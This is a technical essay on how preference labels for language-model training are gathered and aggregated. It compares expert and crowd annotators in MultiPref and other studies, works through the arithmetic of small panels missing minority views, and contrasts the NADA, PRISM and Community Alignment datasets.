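MultiPref consists of 10,461 comparisons between answers written by six language models. Two crowd workers and two experts labelled each comparison, which gives 41,844 labels. Each labeller marked one answer as clearly or slightly better, or called a tie. Labellers also compared the answers separately on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) compares these separate judgements with the labellers' overall preferences.

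*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), which trained reward models on the MultiPref dataset, reports that MultiPref defined an expert as someone with a graduate degree in the relevant subject. Such a degree is a sensible requirement for checking an answer about chemistry or contract law, but it doesn't make anyone an expert in values. People with graduate degrees may also differ from other crowd workers in age, income or outlook, so a difference between the two groups' labels need not come from knowledge.

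Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that the four labellers disagreed about the winner on about 39% of pairs, excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Agreement was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.268, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. This analysis did not separate the experts from the crowd workers.

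### How often the pools choose different winners

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) did separate them. The paper is an August preprint by a single independent researcher, and nobody has replicated it yet. MultiPref's creators had assumed that labellers within a group do not vary, but Jha found that the two experts who labelled a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time.

Each pool had only two labellers, so a disagreement within a pool left no majority. Jha's main analysis therefore keeps only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these (about 680). They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 (about 265). In the other disagreements, one pool called a tie and the other picked a winner.

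Jha also tried several rules for breaking ties within a pool. A and B are the two responses in a comparison, and the dataset's labels favour B by 1.78 to 1:

| Rule when a pool's two labels differ | Pools give different labels (%) | Opposite winners (%) | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the comparison out | 23.6 | 9.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Count it as a tie | 41.2 | 2.5 | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9 | 29.8 | 0 of 6 |
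| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6 | 9.4 | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8 | 16.8 | 4 of 6 |

The figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule. The 2.5% figure comes from the same reversals as the 9.2% figure, about 265 of them, divided by all 10,461 comparisons instead of only the unanimous ones.

The paper doesn't report how often two crowd workers agreed, but the rate can be estimated from its other numbers. The experts agreed on about 5,220 comparisons, and the crowd workers split on about 2,335 of those. The number of comparisons on which exactly one pool split can be worked out from two rows of the table. When a split counts as a tie, a split pool differs from a unanimous one only if the unanimous pool picked a winner. This happened on about 3,630 comparisons, excluding the 680 on which both pools were unanimous but differed. When a split is instead resolved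 by preferring A, then B, then a tie, a split pool always has a winner, so the pools can differ without choosing opposite winners only if one was unanimous for a tie. This adds about 1,165 comparisons, excluding the 415 on which the other pool was also unanimous.

Exactly one pool therefore split on about 4,795 comparisons. On about 2,460 of these, the experts split and the crowd workers were unanimous. Both pools were unanimous on another 2,885, so the crowd workers agreed with one another on about 5,345 comparisons, or 51%. The experts agreed with one another on 49.9%, so neither pool was clearly more consistent.

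The paper has no baseline for how much the pools' labels would differ by chance. Suppose all four labellers came from a single pool, and that for every comparison 68% of it preferred one response, 16% preferred the other and 16% called a tie. Two labellers would then disagree 49% of the time. When the two labellers in each pair agreed, the two pairs would still give different labels in 18% of cases and choose opposite winners in 9%. These rates are close to the ones Jha measured, although in this example the pairs differ only by chance.

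Real comparisons vary in how one-sided they are, which would probably lower the 18% and the 9%. The example therefore does not prove that experts and crowd workers are alike, but it does mean that an unknown part of the 23.6% reflects differences between individuals. Shuffling each comparison's four labels between the pools and repeating the analysis would show how large that part is.

A second dataset in the paper gives another reason for caution. MT-Bench is a set of test questions for chat models, and its creators and recruited experts both judged some of the same answers. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. This gap was about as large as the one between experts and crowd workers in MultiPref, even though neither MT-Bench group was a crowd.

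### Why a stable ranking does not protect DPO

Jha ranked MultiPref's six models by win rate, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowd's, and the order was the same. Changing the pool of annotators shifted the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models were 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that they had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha drew new samples from the comparisons, the two pools ranked the models differently in 28% of the samples. For ten models spread over the same range of win rates, the estimated chance that at least one changes place is 86%.

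Experts and the crowd can disagree on many comparisons and still rank the models the same way, because a win rate is an average. If the experts switch 100 of the crowd's choices to a model and 100 others away from it, the model's win rate stays the same.

DPO has a separate loss term for every pair, so reversing a label makes training push both responses' probabilities the opposite way. Among the 2,885 unanimous comparisons, switching from the crowd's labels to the experts' would reverse about 265 pairs. About 415 more comparisons would be a preference in one dataset and a tie in the other. Developers often drop ties before training, as Kaufmann and colleagues did.

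The effect on the trained model depends on where expert and crowd labels disagree. Disagreements scattered at random act as noise. If 10% of the labels on a group of similar pairs are reversed, the average loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9, so the policy still learns the majority's choice but stops widening the margin sooner. If the disagreements cluster on one kind of question, such as when to overrule an elderly parent, the model would learn different answers to it from expert labels than from crowd labels.

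Jha found that the pools differed about equally often whether the two models being compared were close in quality or far apart, but did not break the results down by subject. Jha also did not train any model on either pool's labels, and presents the consequences for reward models as a conjecture. The consequences for DPO are inferred from its loss function.

### Model judges lean towards the crowd

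Many developers have a language model label their pairs. To see which pool such judges resemble, Jha had three open-weight models judge a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, presenting the responses in both orders. The table shows how often each judge agreed with each pool's majority on the items where its verdict survived the change of order. The last column gives the crowd's lead on all items, under the scoring rule that Jha had committed to in advance:

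| Judge | Agreement with experts (%) | Agreement with crowd (%) | Crowd's lead (points) | Crowd's lead, all items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9 | 53.8 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7 | 47.9 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2 | 46.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts under both scoring rules, though on all items the confidence intervals for two of them touch zero. An earlier run of the smaller Qwen model on half the sample was also inconclusive. These models therefore probably lean slightly towards the crowd, but the size of the lean is uncertain. This lean is better evidence than the reversal rates that the two pools really differ, because a judge should agree about equally often with two groups drawn from the same population.

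The cause is unknown. Jha first suspected noise in the labels, but withdrew that explanation because the most consistent judge leaned least. These models may instead have learned crowd preferences from their training data, which Jha could not check.

Other choices affected the judges more than the choice of pool did. Changing the order of the responses reversed the verdict on 24 to 45% of items, depending on the judge. When only the output format changed, one judge's verdicts matched its earlier ones on 47.2% of 500 items.

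If a project pays experts to label a few thousand pairs and then uses a model to label many more, its labels may drift back towards the crowd's preferences. The developer can test for this by holding back some expert labels and comparing the model's labels with them, showing the model each pair of responses in both orders.

### How much experts disagree among themselves

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) recruited three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers to invented messages about mental health. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote the answers. After practising with the rating scales for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

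The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or error. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to between 0.223 and 0.556.

The lowest value was for boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their average scores were 2.1 and 3.8, and a label halfway between them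 would match neither standard.

Jafari and colleagues trace the wider disagreement to similar differences in clinical outlook. The lenient psychiatrist asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. The strict one put most weight on the user's cultural context. The third looked for empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold answer might drive the user away. These accounts are plausible, but each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement reflects settled outlooks and how much reflects inconsistent rating.

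The paper's interpretation of the strict psychiatrist's harm scores is also doubtful. Its methods section defines 5 as the best score on every factor, but its results section treats this rater's high scores on the two harm factors as a sign of seeing more danger.

Disagreement was high on the most dangerous subjects. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their average by 0.598 points for answers that risked encouraging suicidal thoughts and by 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. According to the paper's abstract, disagreement was higher for suicide and self-harm than for any other category, but its table shows slightly more for hallucinations, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.137 points on a five-point scale.

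Psychiatrists' scores can have low reliability even when their preference labels agree. If one psychiatrist scores two answers 4 and 3 and another scores them 2 and 1, both would choose the first answer. On boundaries, the strict psychiatrist would have called most pairs a tie. The study had no crowd group, so it cannot show whether psychiatrists disagree more or less than crowd workers would on the same answers.

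Experts can also disagree with their own earlier judgements. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts from language research and the IT industry who scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The paper doesn't give the number of rescored proposals, and its percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so the result is only suggestive.

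In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce each expert's scores. Before adaptation, the model gave the same score as one expert 2.3% of the time and as another 33.8% of the time. The researchers then edited the model's weights using a few examples and a description of the expert. Adding the expert's own written criteria to the description lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one.

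Experts may rely on knowledge they cannot put into words. They also wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some of what they wrote may have been rationalisation. In either case, written criteria are a poor substitute for labelled examples.

The edited models matched the experts best on technical validity (36.4% of scores) and worst on innovativeness (4.1%). The researchers attribute the gap to the outside knowledge and value judgements that some criteria require. Market size does not fit this explanation well, because it also requires outside knowledge but came second at 34.5%. Like the psychiatrist study, this one had no crowd for comparison.

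### What subject knowledge can settle

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared an expert with a crowd on the same items, though these were single comments rather than preference pairs. Six crowd workers labelled German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not. An expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd on 96.3% of the 81 comments where the crowd was unanimous, but with the crowd's majority on only 71.8% of the 39 where it was split.

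Where the crowd was unanimous, the expert added little. Even on the split comments, the expert sided with the majority 71.8% of the time, well above the 50% expected by chance. The expert also agreed with individual crowd workers more than the workers agreed with one another, with an average kappa of 0.65 against 0.47. That comparison is uneven, because the crowd's figure comes from a larger set of 1,200 comments with a lower share of hostile ones.

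The crowd was also more uniform than an ordinary one because the researchers had dropped one worker who passed the attention checks but disagreed too often with the others about whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. Dropping such a worker may remove careless labels, but it may also remove an honest minority view.

Unlike a bare label, the expert's written notes show which distinction the expert applied. For several comments, the expert noted a restrictive position on immigration policy but no clear insult to immigrants as a group. A developer who reads this can decide whether the project should apply the same distinction. Given Lin and colleagues' results, such notes are more useful for checking labels than for replacing them.

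Using experts to check facts is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compared crowd workers' ratings of how true statements were with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. The workers agreed poorly with one another, but their average ratings were higher for statements the professionals judged to be truer. A crowd's average can therefore carry some of the same information as an expert's verdict. Because the study treats the professionals' verdicts as correct, it can't show that professionals judge facts better than a crowd does. For specialised questions, the argument for experts rests mainly on the common-sense point that a labeller has to know a subject to notice mistakes about it.

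Factual errors seem to cause only a small part of the disagreement over ordinary chat answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues read MultiPref pairs with split labels and recorded the likely causes, allowing more than one for each pair. Errors and similar defects played a part in 14% of pairs, compared with 38% for length, 20% for formatting and 20% for an unclear prompt. In 20%, both responses refused the request or pushed back on it, and the labellers disagreed about which did so better. The researchers may have missed errors that only a specialist would recognise. Even so, subject experts have no special authority on how long an answer should be, and only limited authority on when a model should refuse.

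MultiPref's labellers judged truthfulness separately from overall preference, so its data could be used to test the division between facts and values directly. If subject knowledge helps with facts, the experts should agree with one another more than the crowd workers do on truthfulness, and this gap should be smaller for overall preference. Jha did not run this comparison.

A developer can build the same separation into a new dataset by asking each expert whether either response contains an error before asking which one is better. Hakimi and colleagues found that dividing a question this way may help. When they asked only whether a comment was anti-immigrant, agreement was very low, with a kappa of 0.175. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale when they asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups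 negatively. They had also recruited and screened new workers, so the wording may not explain the whole improvement.

In the example of the father's keys, an expert's answer to the first question could reasonably settle whether a response misdescribes the driving assessment. But the dataset should record the expert's choice between two accurate responses as one person's view.

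## What a small panel can represent

If an expert's choice between two accurate responses reflects only that expert's view, a panel of seven can represent at most seven views. Whether that is enough depends on what the trained model should do when people disagree.

### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a language model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Asked about the father's keys, such a model would give the case both for waiting for a driving assessment and for taking the keys now.

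A steerable model answers from a perspective that the user or developer names, such as a religious tradition or a rule that road safety comes first. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of that population favour the assessment, the model recommends it 70% of the time.

Overton pluralism requires labellers who know which positions exist and can recognise a fair account of each, but they don't have to hold them all. One well-read expert can label a response that explains both sides as better than one that explains a single side. Steerability requires labels sorted by perspective, so the dataset has to record who made each choice, or why. Distributional pluralism requires labellers whose opinions occur in roughly the same proportions as in the population. A small panel may therefore be enough for Overton pluralism but far too small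 for distributional pluralism.

DPO makes the third goal even harder, whoever does the labelling, because at small values of $\beta$ its best policy gives the majority's answer almost every time. The policy would give that answer 70% of the time if, for instance, $\beta$ were 1 and the reference model gave the two answers equal probability, but developers rarely train this way. Sorensen and colleagues also report early evidence that standard alignment training reduces distributional pluralism.

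Overton pluralism fits preference training better. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the suggestion that ordinary training may already be compatible with it, since longer answers typically include a few different perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to put several views into one answer.

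Each form also has weaknesses that better labelling cannot remove. A model that lists several views can give a fringe position the same weight as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the work may be hard to scale if experts have to decide which answers are reasonable. Steering a model towards a broadly defined group can produce a stereotype of that group. A distributional model repeats common opinions even when they are harmful. Its developer first has to choose a population to match, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends stating this choice openly for all three forms, because a model can reflect the views of a country as a whole and still misrepresent a group within it.

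### The chance of missing a view

Suppose that 15% of people hold a certain view, and that a developer picks labellers at random. The chance that none of $n$ labellers holds it is $0.85^n$. The table also shows the result for a view that 5% of people hold:

| Labellers who judge the pair | Nobody holds the 15% view | Nobody holds the 5% view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 95% |
| 3 | 61% | 86% |
| 7 | 32% | 70% |
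| 10 | 20% | 60% |
| 19 | 5% | 38% |
| 59 | Below 0.1% | 5% |

This calculation does not depend on the size of the pool. In a pool of a thousand people, about 150 would hold the view held by 15%, but if only three of the thousand vote on each pair, 61% of pairs still get no vote from anyone who holds that view.

The pairs that miss the view are distributed differently, though. In a dataset of 2,000 pairs with three crowd votes each, about 900 of the 6,000 votes come from people who hold the view, spread over roughly 770 pairs. If a fixed panel of three labels everything instead, there is a 61% chance that the view is missing from all 2,000 pairs and a 39% chance that at least one panellist applies it to every pair. The crowd's dataset almost certainly contains the view, and a developer who kept labeller identities can look for it. If no panellist holds the view, no later analysis of the labels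 can recover it.

However, a dataset that keeps only the majority's choice on each pair would discard most of the crowd's 900 votes. Assuming everyone else chooses the opposite response, two other labellers would outvote the person who holds the view on most of the pairs where these votes occur, and the view would win on about 6% of pairs.

A panel of seven is also too small to measure how common a view is. The share of panellists who hold it can only be 0%, 14%, 29% and so on. For a view held by 15% of people, the standard error is more than 13 percentage points, compared with about one point for a thousand randomly chosen people.

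### When selection is not random

In practice, neither expert panels nor paid crowds are random samples. The crowds consist of people who have signed up to a labelling platform, speak the right language and accept the pay.

A larger crowd does not correct this kind of bias. If 15% of the public hold a view but only 5% of a platform's workers do, a random sample of a thousand workers will give an estimate close to 5%. Experts can differ from the public even more, because they often share a profession and an education. If only 2% of the eligible experts hold the view, a random panel of seven will miss it 87% of the time, compared with 32% for a panel drawn at random from the public.

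Deliberate selection can also help a panel. An organiser who knows that a view exists can reserve a seat for someone who holds it, which guarantees that the view is included. With so few seats, this works much better than drawing names at random. But it protects only the views the organiser has thought of, and a single panellist may be a poor representative of everyone who shares the view.

The usual way to recruit a varied group is to set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity or country. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) treats such traits as proxies for values rather than direct measures. A panel on elderly drivers can meet all its quotas and still consist of seven people who would put the father's independence first. It would make more sense to ask candidates how they have handled such cases and choose people who handled them differently.

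Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, compare building a preference dataset to running a survey. They want developers to define the target population, recruit by quota and use several channels to reach people whom one platform would miss. They also propose collecting information about the labellers so that developers can later give more weight to underrepresented groups. Reweighting works when a crowd includes a few members of each group, but it cannot make up for a group's absence from the panel.

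### A panel of seven scholars

The NADA dataset (Normative Alignment Data) shows what a small panel can do when it isn't trying to represent a population. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) recruited seven experts in subjects such as Islamic law, ethics and theology, all of them PhD holders or doctoral candidates. The experts spent about a year turning a written framework, based on Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions, into training data. They worked in three teams, each under a scholar with more than 15 years of academic experience. Sencar and colleagues say that the data do not represent the distribution of opinion among Muslims.

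The experts first looked for questions that existing models answered badly. They rated three models' answers to each question as great, acceptable or unacceptable, and kept the question only if at least one answer was unacceptable. They then supplied a better response by writing a new one, revising a model's answer or adapting outside sources. Forming the pairs took little extra work, since the experts had already marked the answers that would become the rejected responses. This produced 5,386 pairs from 2,243 prompts. An expert supplied the chosen response in 91% of the pairs, and the chosen response in the other 9% was a model's answer that an expert had accepted.

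The framework required responses to acknowledge legitimate scholarly disagreement and, where appropriate, to distinguish positions with broad consensus from majority and minority ones. This comes close to Overton pluralism within one tradition. An expert who follows the majority position can still describe the minority one accurately, so the odds in the table above matter much less for this kind of data.

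When the expert reviewers could not agree sufficiently on the preferred response, they left the example out. Sencar and colleagues say this affected a small number of cases, typically questions that allowed several plausible interpretations or needed especially nuanced treatment. The dataset can therefore teach a model to describe disputes that the panel knew how to describe, but it omits some of the disputes that divided the panel. Keeping those cases, with each expert's choice and reasons, would have taken little extra work and shown later users the framework's limits.

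The panel was also smaller than seven for any one subject, because the teams chose their own questions and had different interests. More than half of one team's prompts were theological, while another team concentrated on misconceptions about Islam and the life of the Prophet. When the researchers compared prompts for similarity, 80% of a prompt's ten nearest neighbours came from the same team, compared with 39% if the teams had mixed at random. Team leads reviewed some of one another's work, but on many subjects the data mostly reflect the two or three people who wrote about them.

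### What the NADA pairs added

To test the data, Sencar and colleagues trained three versions of a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. All three went through SFT and DPO on a large existing collection. One version also received the experts' 2,782 SFT examples, and another received both those examples and the preference pairs. The three team leads then compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written which. The table gives percentages of all their judgements:

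| Comparison | First model wins | Second model wins | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against expert SFT | 14.4 | 51.3 | 19.8 | 14.4 |
| Baseline against expert SFT and pairs | 12.7 | 45.8 | 22.8 | 18.8 |
| Expert SFT against expert SFT and pairs | 20.9 | 28.0 | 36.4 | 14.7 |

The expert SFT examples clearly changed the model, although they made up only about 0.1% of its SFT data. Some of the gain may come from length, since the average answer grew from 152 words to 340 and longer answers were more likely to win. The framework called for context and explanation, which take space, so the researchers could not separate better reasoning from wordiness.

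The last row isolates the effect of the pairs, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = .166). Length does not confound this comparison, because the two models' answers were almost the same length on average. Two of the three judges preferred the model trained on the pairs, but the third chose it slightly less often than the other model, in 10.0% of cases against 10.7%. This contradicts the paper's description of the direction of the result as consistent across the judges.

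The effect may have been small because the pairs repeated what the model had already learned. Their chosen responses came largely from the same work as the SFT examples, so the main new information was which answers to avoid. The 150 questions may also have been too few to detect a modest gain. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations or show how pairs labelled by a crowd would have performed.

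The judges also agreed very little. Kappa was 0.142 over all three comparisons and 0.036 for the one that isolates the effect of the preference pairs, barely above chance. The three judges had led the teams, helped to develop the framework and written the test questions. They were well placed to judge whether an answer followed the framework, but their verdicts are not independent evidence that the answer is good. Although they shared a tradition and had worked together for a year, they disagreed enough that a single judge's verdicts would have differed noticeably depending on who was chosen.

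### Broader recruitment in PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited in the opposite way. In late 2023 they asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. The models are long out of date, but the findings about people are still useful.

Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. The samples from Britain and the United States matched census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate country studies so that the countries with the most active workers would not dominate. Even so, the participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

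Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89. Ratings for whether a model should reflect their own values averaged 54 and spread widely in both directions. People evidently differ on how far a model should share their values, as well as on what those values should be.

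Some differences were between demographic groups. Older people talked to the models about elections more than younger people did, and participants in every other region raised abortion less often than Americans. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. Rankings from random samples of 100 participants were noisy, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. Individuals also differed when they asked the same question. Seven conversations from religious participants and seven from irreligious ones opened by asking whether God exists, and people rated the answers differently.

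Kirk and colleagues came close to testing a small panel when they drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from each census-matched sample. Each group picked the model its members rated highest on average, and the researchers measured how well that model suited everyone in the sample. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited people poorly on average.

The makeup of the group mattered as well as its size. In the American sample, all-male groups made worse choices for the population than mixed groups did. Groups of 100 white participants appeared to do slightly better for the population on average than representative groups of the same size, but their choices left non-white participants worse off, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed.

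Even the best single choice left many people unsatisfied. The most widely chosen model in the American sample was the favourite in only 45% of the conversations where it appeared beside a few others. No method of choosing a panel can fix that if everyone has to use the same model. The experiment also tested picking a finished model rather than training one with DPO, and its small groups were random members of the public, not experts.

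PRISM links each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it, which makes it useful for work on steerable models. For this reason, *PRISM-X* (2026) reuses it to study personalised fine-tuning. PRISM is less useful for studying disagreement over a particular pair, because participants wrote their own prompts, so only one person rated each set of answers.

### Community Alignment and the limits of varied labellers

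Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that recruiting varied people is not enough if the answers they compare all express similar values. The researchers, most of them at Meta, commissioned a survey of nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totalling 15,000 people. Participants chose between short answers to everyday requests. The answers differed along two dimensions from international values research: traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus self-expression.

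People within each country differed a great deal on these requests, but the countries differed little from one another. So five panellists chosen from five different countries might well vary no more than five from a single country.

The 21 language models in the study varied far less than the people did. In English they leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive answers, and their positions matched only 41% of participants' preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same request in the ordinary way, at least one was traditional 15% of the time on average. When the researchers asked a model to write the four answers together and represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

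Zhang and colleagues then tested whether DPO could teach a model a given value, such as traditionalism, from each kind of data. A GPT-4o judge picked the response that better fitted the value, and later compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. Models trained on PRISM's own responses, which 21 models had written, won about half the time, as expected if they had learned nothing, while those trained on responses written to be diverse won about 70 to 90% of the time. SFT and GRPO showed the same pattern. Because the same judge labelled the data and scored the results, the exact win rates are uncertain, but the difference between the two sources of responses is large.

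This finding can be combined with the sampling arithmetic. For a minority view to influence a label, a response that expresses it has to be on offer and someone who holds it has to vote. Suppose again that 15% of people hold the view and that the two events are independent:

| Responses that express the view | Labellers | Chance that the view can influence the label |
|---|---|---|
| On offer 15% of the time | 3 | 6% |
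| On offer 15% of the time | 7 | 10% |
| On offer 15% of the time | Unlimited | 15% |
| On offer 60% of the time | 3 | 23% |

Changing the responses reveals more disagreement than adding any number of labellers. A small panel comparing well-chosen responses can therefore record more disagreement than a large crowd comparing near-identical ones.

Zhang and colleagues used the diverse responses to build a preference dataset called Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two-thirds are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people compared the responses. If those people were a random sample, the chance of missing a view held by 15% of the population would fall to 20%. Labellers explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons.

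The labellers came from a data-labelling platform, not from the nationally representative survey. A subset of 2,215 labellers is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but Zhang and colleagues avoid calling it representative, because they did not match it on education or region as they had in the survey.

### Legitimacy, cost and depth

Here are the three datasets side by side:

| | NADA | PRISM | Community Alignment |
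|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Basis of selection | Academic expertise | Platform workers, with quotas | Platform workers, with balanced subsets |
| Comparisons | 5,386 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Languages | Arabic and English | English | Five |
| Pay | Per example | £9 an hour | $28–90 an hour |

A panel of scholars can claim to speak for a tradition that recognises scholarship, but only among users who accept that tradition and only on questions where learning confers special authority. A crowd's claim rests on inclusion, so it depends on who could take part and whether their answers affected the model. Kirk and colleagues concede that such participation is still limited, because the people who give feedback do not usually share in the benefits.

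*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares labellers to judges in a court, because both have to weigh conflicting principles. A user who feels tired and can't concentrate might need an accurate account of the possible causes, a referral to a doctor or some reassurance, and the labeller decides which matters most. Legal systems develop precedents slowly and have ways to review them, but a label records the choice without the reasons, and a trained model can repeat that choice in millions of conversations.

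A small panel can answer this objection better than a crowd can. Seven people can publish their qualifications, explain contested choices and write dissents. Xu and colleagues point to courts that issue one binding ruling but keep the minority's opinion on record, and they ask developers to release each labeller's choices. Separating the roles would also help. Outside scholars from the same tradition could have written NADA's test questions and judged the models' answers without weakening the panel's expertise.

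Cost depends more on the number of votes and the hourly rate than on the size of the pool. Payments to PRISM's 1,500 participants, for 70 minutes each, come to about £16,000 before platform fees. At Community Alignment's rates, three one-minute votes on each of 2,000 pairs would cost $2,800 to $9,000, and ten votes on each would cost $9,300 to $30,000. The wages would be about the same whether three people or three thousand cast those votes, though a larger pool costs more to recruit and train. The expensive part of NADA was the experts' writing, which one-minute votes do not replace.

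A panel also offers the most depth when its members write answers. A crowd worker can only choose among the answers on the screen, whereas NADA's experts could notice that every answer had confused a historical practice with a religious teaching, and write one that did not. They could also challenge the assumptions in a question. Community Alignment's written explanations provide some of this depth, but they only explain a choice among existing answers.

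A developer can use a broad pool to find the range of views and a panel to write about them. To define the reasonable answers, Sorensen and colleagues suggest, among other methods, surveying a population, grouping the replies and asking how many people find each group reasonable. Zhang and colleagues did something similar on a small scale before their main survey, when about 200 people in each country rated sample answers and wrote their own.

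To cover the question of whether to take the father's car keys, a developer might ask a few hundred people from the intended user group what they would do. Experts on elderly drivers would then write responses that accurately describe every common position, including any that none of the experts holds. Each preference pair could contain one complete response and another that is equally accurate and about as long but omits a position. A panel of three could label these pairs reliably even if all three would take the keys.

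## Turning disagreement into training labels

When labellers disagree about a pair, the developer can run DPO on a single winner, every vote, or the share of votes for each response, or can drop the pair. The right choice depends on why they disagree. If some labellers overlooked an error, the label should match the judgement of those who noticed it. If they weighed the same facts differently, recording only a single winner leaves the disagreement out of the model's training and out of the data others may reuse.

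### Telling mistakes from differing judgements

A 70% majority for the driving assessment can reflect either firm opposing views or general indecision. Collecting votes from more labellers does not distinguish the two, because two different labellers agree 58% of the time in either case ($0.7^2+0.3^2$). Asking the same labeller twice can distinguish them, because people with firm views repeat their choice, while undecided people repeat it only 58% of the time. The second comparison should come weeks later, with the responses in the opposite order, to reduce the influence of memory and position.

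A labeller can also repeat a mistake. Someone who wrongly believes that a driver who fails an assessment has to pay a fine will always reject advice to take one. If the labeller gives this belief as a reason, an expert can correct it. A reason such as "he should have a say in this" contains no factual error, so the vote should stand.

Asking labellers for their reasons is better than guessing them afterwards. In *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, three of the researchers separately judged why labellers had split on 50 pairs from each of two datasets. They agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). The causes also varied between datasets. Errors and similar defects contributed to 24% of the splits in HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset, compared with 14% in MultiPref. Refusals on safety grounds contributed to 16% of the splits in MultiPref and to none in HelpSteer2. These 2024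 figures describe answers by older models, so a developer should examine a sample of the splits in their own dataset.

A split along group lines also points to a real difference in judgement, because careless slips should be about equally common among, for example, men and women. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had people in the United States and Germany rate a language model's answers to prompts about gender. For the same answers, men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness.

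Any one labeller's judgements are still hard to predict from their group. In the same data, agreement on toxicity within each group was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Members of a group can also share a misconception, so a group pattern alone does not prove that a disagreement is about values.

### What each rule does to a minority view

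Take again a view held by 15% of labellers, with three randomly chosen labellers on each pair and everyone else choosing the opposite response. The minority view wins a majority vote if at least two of the three hold it:

$$3\,(0.15)^2(0.85)+(0.15)^3\approx 0.061$$

The table compares this 6% with the results of other rules:

| Rule | Pairs kept | Share of the training signal that follows the minority view |
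|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | All | 6% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 62% | 0.5% |
| One vote picked at random | All | 15% |
| Every vote kept | All | 15% |
| Soft label | All | 15% |

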